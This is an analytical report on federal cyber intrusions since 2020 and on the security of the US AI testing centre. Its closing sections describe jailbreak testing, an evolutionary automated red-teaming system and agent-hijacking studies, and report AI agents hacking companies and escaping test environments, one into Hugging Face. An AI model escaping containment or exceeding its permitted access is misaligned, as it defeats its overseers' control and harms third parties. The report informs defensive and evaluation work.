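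An agency that runs its own BeyondTrust server avoids the danger of a stolen cloud key, which led to the 2024 breach, but becomes responsible for patching a powerful server that usually faces the internet. The October attack was on a self-hosted server, according to The Hacker News' *China-Linked Hackers Exploited BeyondTrust Zero-Day to Take Over Remote Support Servers* (2026). Limiting which computers the tool can reach, and when, helps with either setup.

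### The November 2026 hack of Treasury's financial crimes bureau

On November 24, 2026, Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) announced that someone had gained unauthorised access to "a limited subset of its systems". It took some systems offline as a precaution. Its website for filing reports stayed up, though some services may have been unavailable, according to *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* (Greig, 2026). FinCEN extended the deadlines for affected filers to December 30, according to *FinCEN hack* (Constantin, 2026).

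FinCEN collects the reports that banks must file about customers whose transactions look suspicious, and it keeps a database of companies' real owners. A criminal or a foreign intelligence service could use the reports to learn whom American banks suspect, and the people named may have done nothing wrong. Within a day or so of the announcement, a spokesperson said investigators had no evidence of a breach of either database. That assessment could change, since the number of computers counted in the 2024 breach quadrupled after the first count. DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *Treasury’s financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack* that FinCEN had not disclosed what information the hackers might have seen.

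Nobody had claimed responsibility by late November. Reports of the hack mentioned earlier Chinese intrusions at Treasury, but no public evidence connects them to this one. ThreatRoundup's *FinCEN Pulls Systems Offline After Hackers Get In* (2026) noted that no one had published how the hackers got in or named a flaw. They might have come through a supplier, as in 2024, or stolen an employee's password.

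## Federal defences since 2020, tested against the intrusions

The four main intrusions took different routes, so a defence that works against one can easily miss the others.

| Intrusion | Route | Power gained | Dwell time | Who detected it | Known losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, Russia's SVR | Backdoor in SolarWinds' signed updates, plus other ways in | Control of monitoring servers, then forged login tokens | About 23 months at SolarWinds, nearly eight at the Justice Department | FireEye, a security company and fellow victim | Email at Treasury, Justice and other agencies |
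| 2023, Storm-0558 | Stolen Microsoft signing key and a missing check | Forged tokens for almost any Exchange Online mailbox | At least six weeks | The State Department | About 60,000 State emails, plus the commerce secretary's mail |
| 2024, Silk Typhoon | Stolen BeyondTrust API key | Remote access to computers at Treasury's headquarters | Two to three months | BeyondTrust | More than 3,000 files, from over 400 computers |
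| 2025, Chinese state groups and others | Flaws in SharePoint servers that agencies ran | Control of the server and its machine keys | Probably days | Eye Security, a Dutch company | No confirmed loss of sensitive data |

Dwell times have been shorter since 2020, but federal defences seem to deserve little of the credit. Companies discovered three of the four intrusions, and State Department staff discovered the other.

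### What GAO found in 2020

On December 15, 2020, two days after CISA ordered agencies to disconnect Orion, GAO published *Information Technology* (2020), an audit of how 23 large civilian agencies manage the risks from their suppliers. The audit checked the agencies against seven basic practices from NIST's guidance, including putting an executive in charge, keeping track of suppliers, reviewing a supplier before buying, and checking products for tampering before installing them.

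None of the 23 agencies had fully adopted all seven practices, and 14 had adopted none. Only six agencies had adopted the most common practice, and one practice had no adopters. GAO made 145 recommendations. If it made one for each missing practice, the agencies had adopted 16 of a possible 161.

Agencies most often blamed a lack of federal guidance, and several said they were waiting for a government-wide council to issue some. But NIST had published guidance in 2015, and OMB had required agencies to manage these risks since 2016, so they had little reason to wait. Seventeen agencies accepted all of GAO's recommendations, and one rejected all of them.

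The seven practices probably would not have kept the SVR out. Of these, checking products for tampering is aimed most directly at a backdoor like Sunburst, but FireEye's experts found Sunburst only after tracing their own break-in to an Orion server. An agency's buyers would have had no such clue. The other practices would have been more useful once the backdoor was known. An agency with a good record of its suppliers could have quickly worked out where it ran Orion and what Orion could reach.

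Progress was slow at first. In May 2021, six of the 23 agencies updated GAO on their work, and none had fully carried out the recommendations, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2021).

Later figures cover cybersecurity in general. Business Insurance's *Federal agencies must step up cybersecurity* (2023) reported that agencies had yet to fully carry out about 190 of the 335 recommendations GAO made in public reports since 2010. GAO (2026) put the total since 2010 at about 4,000 as of April 2026 and said agencies had acted on about 3,300. The two counts clearly cover different sets of recommendations, and "acted on" may be a looser standard than "fully carried out".

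No public count seems to exist for the 145 supply-chain recommendations alone. GAO also replaced the agencies' names with random numbers in the public version of the audit, so outsiders can't check whether Treasury, for example, was one of the 14.

### Supplier attestations and software ingredient lists

In May 2021 President Biden signed an executive order on cybersecurity that led to new rules for companies selling software to the government. From 2022, OMB required agencies to collect from each supplier an attestation, which is a signed statement that it follows secure development practices. CISA published a standard form in 2024. *Software De-Simplified*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the form as a response to SolarWinds and to smaller attacks blamed on suppliers' poor development practices.

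The form asked suppliers to confirm, among other things, that they protected their build systems, kept them separate from other systems and used multifactor login. If the form had existed in 2019, SolarWinds might have tightened its build system to sign honestly, which would have made the SVR's job harder. But the company could also have signed in good faith with the hackers already inside. The government took the supplier's word and did not routinely inspect anything.

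Attestation would probably have done less to prevent the later intrusions. The form had no specific question about replacing old signing keys, which Microsoft had failed to do in the 2023 case. The deadlines for collecting forms had passed by December 2024, so Treasury should probably have had one from BeyondTrust when hackers used the company's key. In 2025, hackers exploited accidental flaws in SharePoint, of a kind that even careful developers sometimes leave.

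Biden's order also promoted the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a program. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used component, customers can check SBOMs to see which of their products contain that component. Customers with an SBOM for BeyondTrust's software, for example, could have seen that it included PostgreSQL, the database program in which Rapid7 found a flaw.

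A software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists a product's components, would not have revealed any of the four intrusions. The SVR hid Sunburst inside one of SolarWinds' own components, which would have appeared on the list as usual. SBOMs don't cover stolen keys, and the SharePoint flaws were in Microsoft's own product. An SBOM for BeyondTrust's product might not have included the outside application through which the hackers reached the company's key.

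#### The loosening in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, days before he left office, President Biden ordered a system in which suppliers would send CISA evidence for their attestations and CISA would check it. These checks would have fixed the form's main weakness. President Trump cancelled the plan that June, before it took effect.

OMB then dropped the attestation requirement. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, OMB director Vought (2026) withdrew both Biden-era memos on January 23, 2026. His memo, M-26-05, is still the current policy. Agencies may still ask for the form or an SBOM, but each agency head now decides what to require, based on the agency's own risk assessment. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) notes that agencies must still keep complete inventories of their software and hardware.

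Vought called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and said it put compliance ahead of real spending on security. He also said it kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and ignored insecure hardware.

The attestations had also created some uncertainty for suppliers, according to *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026), an alert for government contractors. Companies worried in particular about liability, since a false statement to the government can lead to a fraud case. Executives were also wary of vouching for the open-source code, written by others, that most commercial software includes.

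It is fair to call attestation unproven, because nobody has shown that the forms prevented an intrusion, and they would have done little in at least three of these four cases. But suppliers had been signing them for less than two years, and there is no evidence that agencies will do better on their own. Most agencies had done little about supplier risks by 2020, even though OMB required them to, and they are unlikely to do more now that OMB has relaxed its requirements.

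The change may not save suppliers much work either. A company that sells to 20 departments could previously fill in one standard form for all of them, but now each department can write its own questions.

Agencies no longer have to request SBOMs, but the guidance for those that do has improved. The January memo advises agencies that want an SBOM from a cloud supplier to ask for one covering the systems that run the service. It also directs agencies to look at hardware, which the old rules had left out. In July 2026 CISA issued a new baseline for what an SBOM should contain, according to *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance* (Smith, 2026). The earlier version came from NTIA, the Commerce bureau whose email the SVR had read.

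### Zero-trust design

Office networks used to largely trust anyone already inside. In a zero-trust design, a system checks every request, wherever it comes from, and gives each user and program only the access it needs. In January 2022 OMB gave agencies until the end of September 2024 to meet zero-trust goals, including logins that are hard to phish and better encryption inside networks.

This approach would have been most useful against the SolarWinds backdoor. An Orion server limited to the connections it needed could not have contacted the hackers and would have been hard to use to reach other machines.

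Zero trust would have been much less useful once the hackers could forge login tokens. A zero-trust system relies on its login service to confirm who is making each request, and a forged token passes that check. Storm-0558's forged tokens worked on the State Department's mail for the same reason, no matter how well State had arranged its own network. When agencies move trust from the network to the login service, they make the keys that sign login tokens even more valuable to steal.

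Zero trust would probably have shortened the 2024 intrusion or made it smaller. Treasury's help desk needed to reach many computers, but it did not need access to all of them at any hour without the employee's approval. With tighter limits, the hackers might have reached 20 machines instead of more than 400.

OMB's strategy encouraged agencies to stop relying on private networks for protection, and told each of them to make at least one internal application safely available over the internet. Its effect on the 2025 attacks depends on how an agency carried it out. Putting SharePoint on the internet could have been harmful, because the attackers' request skipped the product's own login. An agency would have been safe from outsiders if it had put a separate login service in front of the server, but not if it had relied on SharePoint to check users.

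### Logging rules

Better logs would not have stopped any of the four intrusions, but they could have shortened some of them and made the damage easier to measure. After SolarWinds, OMB ordered agencies in August 2021 to keep most logs for 12 months in easily searchable form and another 18 months in storage. Agencies had two years to reach the order's highest logging level, but GAO found in late 2023 that 20 of 23 large agencies had not.

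In May 2026, Vought (2026) wrote in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* that the 2021 logging rules had improved agencies' basic capabilities, but that keeping huge amounts of data without a clear use had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most of them. He withdrew the rules immediately.

Under the new rules, an agency must keep its logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. It must also give CISA and the FBI relevant logs on request after a suspected intrusion. The rules cover systems that companies run for an agency, so they should apply to a service like the one Treasury bought from BeyondTrust.

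A year of logs would have covered every known federal intrusion in these four cases. The first tampered Orion updates went out less than nine months before FireEye discovered them, and the later intrusions were shorter. Keeping only a year of logs would be a bigger problem at a company like SolarWinds, where the hackers had been inside for about 23 months, but these rules do not cover suppliers' internal networks.

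The memo is inconsistent about how long logs must stay searchable. Its list of minimum requirements sets six months, but its scale for measuring progress requires only three months at Level 3, the highest level with a deadline. Level 4, which requires six months, is optional. An agency could therefore meet every deadline and still fall short of the minimum. This matters because staff can run automatic checks on searchable logs immediately but must first restore older logs from storage.

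The timing drew criticism too. CISA had 90 days to publish the detailed design that agencies must follow, and they then had another 90 days to write their plans. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, told CyberScoop that this gave agencies a reason not to budget for logging for at least six months (*White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging*). He had worked for Biden's national cyber director, but his point is good, and OMB could easily have kept the old rules until the new ones were ready. In the same article, John Harmon of Elastic, which sells software for searching logs, praised the memo's focus and flexibility.

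If CISA published its design on time, agencies have until about December 18, 2026 to reach Level 1, which requires useful logs from only half of a system's equipment. They would have until July 2027 to reach Level 3, which requires useful logs from 90 percent.

The State Department's discovery of the 2023 theft is the best argument for the defences adopted since 2020. But detailed logs don't guarantee that an agency will detect a breach, since Treasury had them in 2024 and still learned of its breach from BeyondTrust.

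### The 2026 breach at Homeland Security

A 2026 breach at the Department of Homeland Security is a useful test of whether agencies act on the warnings they get. Hackers entered the Homeland Security Information Network (HSIN), which federal, state and local governments use to share intelligence and coordinate emergency responses. At the time, officials were also using it to help protect the football World Cup, according to SC Media's *DHS investigating breach of intelligence sharing platform* (2026). No public evidence connects the breach to a supplier, so it is better evidence about detection than about supply chains.

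Automated systems flagged suspicious activity on the DHS network as early as May 15, but analysts dismissed that alert and a second one as false positives. The department declared a breach on June 4, about three weeks after the first alert. DiMolfetta (2026) first reported the breach in *DHS network intrusion was twice ruled a false positive before breach confirmed*, and TechRadar's *Hackers breached DHS after alarms were twice ruled 'false positives'* (2026) gives the details from an internal summary.

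During those weeks the hackers changed files on the servers, ran malicious code through a legitimate web-server program and installed backdoors. They stole files containing login credentials and deleted logs. Asokan (2026) reported in *The US Department of Homeland Security Confirms Hack* that they also got into a SharePoint system.

The department described HSIN as an old, unclassified system and said there was no sign that the hackers had reached classified networks. Senator Mark Warner, who had chaired the Senate's 2021 hearing on SolarWinds, replied that the information was nonetheless highly sensitive. HSIN holds security plans for major events and details about persons of interest. In July, investigators did not know who the hackers were or whether they had copied any of this information.

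The analysts' mistake is understandable, because dismissing alerts is a large part of their job. If only one alert in 200 is real, for example, an analyst who dismisses every one is right 99.5 percent of the time. State's staff had also seen false alarms from their "Big Yellow Taxi" alert, but they still checked the one that mattered. A second alert on the same sensitive network should have made Homeland Security's analysts more suspicious of the first.

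Staff losses may have made this harder. TechRadar noted that the department and CISA had both lost many workers over the previous year. There is no public evidence that the cuts caused the mistake, but following up on alerts that are probably false alarms takes staff time.

Tougher logging rules would have helped only if the department kept copies of its logs somewhere the hackers could not reach. The May 2026 rules allow agencies to leave logs spread across their systems as long as the department's main security centre can read them. An intruder who controls a server can delete logs that exist only there. At Level 3, agencies must also take regular digital fingerprints of their logs, which can reveal tampering but cannot restore deleted records.

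GAO is reviewing the HSIN breach along with other incidents. GAO will probably also criticise DHS for being slow to tell Congress, according to a person familiar with the review cited in *Watchdog to examine summertime hack of DHS information network, other incidents* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### CISA's cloud-security orders

Poor settings in Microsoft's cloud services can let intruders in or help them stay. After SolarWinds, CISA started a project to define secure settings for these services and build tools to check them. In December 2024 it ordered civilian agencies to adopt the mandatory settings by June 2025.

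The Homeland Security inspector general found that 88 of 102 agencies (86 percent) missed the deadline for adopting all the required settings (Starks, 2026, *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*). By February 2026, 78 agencies (76 percent) still had not adopted them all. The inspector general described this as no improvement, which slightly understates the progress, since ten more agencies had complied. At that pace of ten every eight months, the last agency would finish in about 2031.

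These figures may make agencies look worse than they are, because an agency that missed one setting counts the same as one that ignored the whole order. But some of the missing settings were basic, such as blocking outdated login methods and requiring multifactor login.

Those two settings would have helped against the SVR's simpler methods in 2020, such as trying common passwords on many accounts, but would not have stopped hackers who had stolen an agency's signing key. Storm-0558 forged its tokens with Microsoft's key, so it did not need to log in. The order also did not help with BeyondTrust's service or with SharePoint servers that agencies ran themselves.

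The inspector general concluded that CISA lacks the authority to make agencies carry out its directives fully and on time. The directives are legally binding, but CISA has no practical way to punish an agency that ignores one. Giving CISA that power could be awkward, since an agency may have a good reason for a delay, such as an old program that only works with an outdated login. OMB has more leverage because it oversees agencies' budgets.

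GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026), a narrower audit, reported similar gaps in June. Some of the agencies it examined did not fully monitor the security of their cloud services, and some had not documented how they would respond to an incident.

### Which flaws to fix first

Since 2021 CISA has kept a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited and has set deadlines for agencies to fix them. The directive behind the list required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise them for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

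On June 10, 2026, CISA (2026) replaced those rules with a new directive. Agencies now decide how urgent a flaw is by asking four questions:

- Can outsiders reach the affected machine from the internet?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of exploited flaws?
- Can attackers automate the attack?
- How much control would a successful attacker gain?

Agencies must fix the most dangerous flaws quickly but may put off the rest. In some cases they must also check whether an intruder got in before they installed the fix, which is an improvement.

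Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reported that CISA linked the change to AI, which helps people find more flaws and attackers exploit them sooner. By mid-November 2026, researchers had reported more than 100,000 flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). That is more than 300 a day. Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft alone fixed over 1,400 in October.

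No agency can treat all of these as urgent. The security firm VulnCheck, whose figures Clubic used, found that attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of reported flaws, and this share has stayed roughly level. At that rate, attackers would have exploited about 1,400 of the year's first 100,000 flaws, or four or five a day. That is still a heavy load, but few agencies run all of the affected products. As part of the same shift, CISA also stopped publishing its weekly list of new flaws at the end of September, after 22 years (Geller, 2026, *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach*).

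Organisations were struggling to fix known flaws even before the surge. Tenable, which sells software for finding flaws, cites a report by the telecommunications company Verizon that found organisations had fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The figure covers industry in general, so federal agencies may do better.

Of the four intrusions, the directive would have helped only with the SharePoint attacks of July 2025. SharePoint servers on the internet would have had the highest priority for patching, and the required check for intruders would have shortened some break-ins. But Microsoft had no complete fixes ready when the attacks began, so faster patching might not have kept the hackers out. In 2020 agencies had no flaw to patch, and in 2023 and 2024 the hackers relied on keys that agencies had no way to cancel.

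A list of exploited flaws includes only flaws that attackers have already used on someone. Foreign intelligence services often use a new flaw on their most valuable targets first, and a department like Treasury may be one of them. The group that attacked BeyondTrust's customers in August 2026 had about seven weeks to use the flaw before the company announced it, so no system for ranking known flaws would have helped.

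FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, gave cloud suppliers until December 7, 2026 to adopt its matching requirements for finding and fixing flaws. The requirements cover machines that agencies cannot patch themselves. They might reduce the number of ways into a supplier's systems, but they would not have protected Microsoft's signing key.

### Holding suppliers to account

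The government's most direct attempt to punish a supplier was the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) case against SolarWinds. In October 2023 the SEC, which regulates what companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, accusing them of overstating the strength of the company's security and playing down known risks.

In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the SEC's case, including the claims about what SolarWinds said after Sunburst was discovered and the claim that weak cybersecurity counted as a failure of accounting controls. He let the SEC pursue its claim that a security statement on the company's website, which described good password and access practices, had misled investors. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025. SolarWinds and Brown paid no penalty, and no court decided whether the website statement was fraudulent.

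Even a win for the SEC would have helped agencies only a little, because the case was about honesty towards investors, and a company can be honest about mediocre security. Many security managers also feared that suing Brown personally would discourage people in his position from writing down problems. Still, a company that might have to defend its security claims in court has a reason to make them true, and the SEC's retreat weakened that incentive. OMB withdrew the attestation requirement two months later.

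The Cyber Safety Review Board could not fine anyone, but it probably did more to hold a supplier to account. Microsoft corrected its public explanation of the stolen key only after the Board kept asking about it. The Board could not force companies to cooperate, and several of its members worked for the industry, which created possible conflicts of interest. It was meant to review SolarWinds first, but it began with a flaw in Log4j, a free logging component, and never carried out the SolarWinds review.

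In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Board. The department said it wanted to stop the misuse of resources. The Board never finished the investigation it was then conducting into Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

The decision came three weeks after Treasury told Congress about the BeyondTrust breach. BeyondTrust has still not named the application through which the hackers entered its systems, and the Board would have been the obvious body to ask the company for that information. GAO and the inspectors general can investigate how an agency handled a breach, but they audit the government, not its suppliers.

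## The US AI testing centre inside the Commerce Department

The federal rules on suppliers, logs and patching also apply to CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because it is part of NIST, a Commerce Department agency. Hackers read email at the department in 2020 and 2023.

CAISI is very small for its job. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Commerce Department spends 280 times that amount on IT alone. A centre this small can hardly run its own email, logins and security team, so its staff probably depend on NIST and the department for most of their everyday computing.

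### Names, leaders and remit

The government has renamed the centre twice. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST. By October 2026 it had its present name, which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

ABC News's description of CAISI as an independent division of the Commerce Department is a bit misleading, because NIST's director, Arvind Raman, is also the centre's acting head. He holds both posts because the centre has struggled to keep a leader of its own. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April 2026, four days after he took charge. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months.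 Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to Lutnick asking him to explain reports that the White House had pushed Fall out too.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's leaders had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that politics could influence the centre's findings, while others think the connection might bring it more money. The arrangement probably also puts more of the findings on White House computers.

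NIST describes the centre as industry's main contact in the government for testing commercial AI. The centre runs unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also compares American AI with foreign systems and checks the foreign ones for backdoors and other hidden behaviour.

Some of this work helps protect the government's own supply chain. Under an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, the centre helps evaluate AI models that federal agencies are considering buying.

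The centre's evaluations are more sensitive than the word "unclassified" may suggest. A company's unreleased product is a trade secret whether or not the government has classified it, and staff can legally do most of their work with it on ordinary office networks.

### What developers and research partners provide

Five large American developers are known to have testing agreements with CAISI. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024. A spokesperson said in May 2026 that both partnerships were continuing on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements that month. Commerce soon removed a section of its website about the three new agreements without explanation, according to Transformer.

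By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Only a fraction of these have public reports, so most of the results have stayed inside the government and the companies.

According to NIST's slides for an advisory committee (NIST, 2026), the agreements with developers give staff privileged access to models before and after release and let them share results with the developer in confidence. Developers also waive their terms of service so that staff can try to get around the models' safeguards, which is known as jailbreaking. Some versions that developers supply have reduced safeguards or none. A model that refuses to discuss a dangerous subject might still contain a lot of information about it, which testers can measure more easily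 if the model doesn't refuse.

The slides do not list developers' internal documents, but testers would normally need some, such as instructions for using an unreleased model or a description of its safeguards. They would also need accounts or API keys to reach a model on the developer's machines. The centre probably holds both kinds of material, though this is an inference from how such testing works.

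Under separate agreements, research groups also give the centre access to private benchmarks, which are sets of test questions that their creators keep secret. Its partners include METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and SecureBio, which studies biological risks. If the questions leaked, a developer could train a model on them, and the model's score would then mean very little. Some partners also share confidential business data that helps the centre track how widely people use AI.

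### What the centre produces

CAISI's own results may be as sensitive as anything it receives. An evaluation of an unreleased model can include the model's scores on hacking and biology tests, along with any requests that got past its safeguards.

The centre has also automated part of the search for weaknesses with its Automated Red-Teaming system. The system uses an evolutionary search, which tries many attacks on a model, keeps the most successful, alters them slightly and tries again. The aim is to measure how much effort it takes to break each model. According to the slides, the system finds strong attacks against leading models, so the centre presumably has attacks that worked at least until developers fixed the weaknesses.

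Some of the material is harmless. The centre built a copy of Google's office software and filled it with thousands of invented files to study agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions in a document or email take over an AI agent that reads it. The copy puts no real correspondence at risk, and it doesn't show which email service the staff use.

The centre shares its findings with other departments. CAISI chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, whose other members are Homeland Security (including CISA), Energy, Defense, NSA and the National Institutes of Health. One of the taskforce's goals is to distribute findings to national security agencies. A report could therefore leak from a partner even if CAISI protects its own copy perfectly. Energy and Homeland Security have both confirmed breaches since 2020.

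### Whether the centre holds model weights

No public record seems to show that CAISI holds the weights of any American company's unreleased model. The phrase "privileged access" could mean that staff send questions to a model on the developer's machines, or that they receive a copy. For most tests the first arrangement is much more likely, since the weights are among a developer's most valuable assets and a voluntary agreement gives it little reason to share them.

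The centre has probably run its own copies of some open-weight Chinese models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Anyone can download these models, so a thief would gain nothing by stealing the centre's copies.

Classified testing might give the government control of model weights that it had previously only used remotely. The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI support tests in classified environments, according to CDO Magazine. A tester on a classified network can't simply connect to a model on a developer's ordinary servers, so someone would probably have to install a copy on a classified machine, perhaps one run by a cloud company.

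NIST is also helping to write security standards for the data centres that run advanced AI. In March 2026 it was still planning a workshop and a study of the gaps in existing standards.

#### Tests that leave the data with their owners

In March 2026 the centre began a research project with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops free software for computing on data held by different organisations. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two will study ways to evaluate AI when the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential. The project could reduce how much confidential material testers need to hold.

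In systems of this kind, a tester typically writes a program using made-up sample data and sends it to the organisation that holds the real data. That organisation checks the program, runs it on its own machines and returns only the result. An intruder in the tester's network could steal the program and the result, but not the real data.

This would help protect against nearly all the intrusions in this history, because a hacker who controls a tester's email or desktop can't copy files the tester never received. But the result itself may be the most sensitive part. OpenMined's software would also be one more outside product to trust, and a backdoor in it could be especially harmful because the software would connect organisations that otherwise keep their data apart.

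The agreement covers research, and NIST's examples of its uses are measurements of AI's effects on work and productivity. It doesn't show that the centre tests unreleased models this way. Those tests may be harder to convert, since a tester trying to jailbreak a model usually has to read its answers and adjust the next attempt.

### The suppliers behind the centre's computers

There seems to be no public list of the products that CAISI's staff use. A few records describe IT at NIST or the Commerce Department, but guesses about the centre based on them vary in quality.

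| Service | What public records document | What they suggest about CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Email | The centre publishes a contact address ending in nist.gov. Commerce used Microsoft's Exchange Online in 2023. | It uses NIST's email, probably supplied by Microsoft |
| Logins | Hackers entered the email of NTIA, another Commerce bureau, with forged tokens in 2020. | Staff probably use a NIST login service, but its supplier is unclear |
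| Desktops and help desk | The department's handbook does not list NIST among the users of its central service. | NIST probably provides these, or hires a company to do so |
| Purchasing | NIST staff use the department's purchasing software. | The centre's orders probably go through it too |
| AI office tools | NIST's plans for its staff include meeting transcription, chatbots and coding assistants. | The centre's staff can probably use some of them |
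| Classified networks | A Commerce team runs classified email and links to SIPRNet and JWICS. | The centre could use these, or work at another agency |

The centre probably uses Microsoft's email, but this is a guess. After the 2023 theft, Commerce tried to find out from Microsoft whether the hackers had reached the department's bureaus, which would have made little sense if the bureaus used other companies' email. If the guess is right, Microsoft both gives the centre early access to its AI models and runs the email system in which the centre's staff may discuss competitors' models.

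AI office tools add suppliers that did not exist at the time of SolarWinds. If staff used a transcription service while talking to a developer about an unreleased model, the supplier would have a record of the conversation. NIST reviews AI suppliers' licences and terms before it adopts their products. Its slides on this work put the word "negotiate" in quotation marks, perhaps because a government laboratory has little power to change a big company's standard terms. Reviewing the terms also does not replace checking how well the supplier protects its systems.

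Contracts and audits would help outsiders only a little. A contract can show that NIST bought a product without showing which offices installed it, and a large purchase by the department may cover many bureaus. The inspector general rates the whole Commerce Department each year, so the department could score well despite problems at a centre this small, or poorly because of failings at another bureau.

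CAISI very likely uses NIST's ordinary office systems, though this is not documented. Nobody has shown publicly that hackers have entered the centre's own accounts or that it uses a remote-support product like BeyondTrust's.

### The June 2026 order and classified testing

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that gave other agencies the central role in testing models' hacking abilities. It directed the Treasury secretary and the heads of NSA and CISA to create a classified benchmark for those abilities, according to a letter from Republican senator Budd (2026). The NSA director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

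Models that score above a classified threshold become "covered frontier models". The government asks participating developers to provide these models for up to 30 days before first releasing them to "trusted partners", organisations selected for early access. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this design because the NSA director both helps set the standard and makes the final decision on whether a model meets it. It recommends that government-funded research centres check the work and that NIST publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

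The move has clear security benefits. Classified networks are much harder to reach through commercial software, and none of the known intrusions at Treasury got into its classified systems. Secret test questions would also be safer on a classified network than on an office laptop.

But the order covers only hacking abilities, so tests for biological and chemical risks stay where they were. CAISSI's remit also still includes unclassified cybersecurity evaluations. The order brings in Treasury, which had files stolen from more than 400 computers in 2024. Treasury staff will presumably use unclassified email to discuss some parts of the process, such as meeting times and which companies are taking part.

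#### The tests completed in August

The administration finished designing the tests by the order's deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Developers can choose whether to take part. On August 3, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that a White House official did not explain how the government would measure the models or report the results.

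More than a month later, the White House had not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The White House's cyber office then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

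There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but less reason to withhold which agencies receive a model and who is responsible for protecting it. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the new tests have reduced the amount of sensitive material at CAISI or just created a second collection elsewhere.

### Whether the centre has stopped publishing

News reports and NIST's website seem to conflict on whether the centre still publishes its evaluations. A week after the June order, The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* repeats the Journal's account. In November, the Associated Press still said the centre had stopped publishing its research.

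Yet NIST has released several of the centre's documents since June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report, is dated July 8, and NIST (2026) released it on July 17. Also in July, the centre and the UK AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. NIST reported that Kimi K3's safeguards had not prevented it from attempting to develop cyberattacks. NIST's list of releases also includes new guidance and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people with a task, as well as an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August.

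All the models named in these later releases are Chinese, and their developers had published the weights or were about to. The pause therefore most likely applies to reviews of American companies' models. It could also have been a short pause that officials later relaxed for some reports. Either way, it is too strong to say the centre has stopped publishing altogether.

The centre clearly still has results for American models. In its report on GLM-5.2, it judged that model's hacking abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and it needed scores for both to make that comparison.

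The reports on Chinese models also no longer cover propaganda and censorship, according to reporting cited in Khanna's letter, although the administration's AI plan had asked the centre to study both. Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish its research where possible, arguing that open findings help other researchers.

The pause also affects security, because every unpublished evaluation adds to the material that NIST must protect. A result that the centre never publishes has to stay secret for as long as it is useful to someone, rather than for the few weeks before publication.

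### The October guidance on tests that go wrong

An AI institute also has to keep the models it tests from escaping. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI disclosed that an agent had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Khanna's letter describes a similar escape by Kimi K3 in August, during tests by an outside group.

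CAISSI, NSA and CISA responded in October with NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It gives organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents ten voluntary practices covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break its operator's rules or security measures. Actions count as instructed if an attacker caused them through hidden instructions or a backdoor planted in the model. An evaluator who finds a model behaving strangely therefore has to work out whether it acted on its own or an outsider was directing it. That may be difficult, and the evaluator should contain the model before trying to find out.

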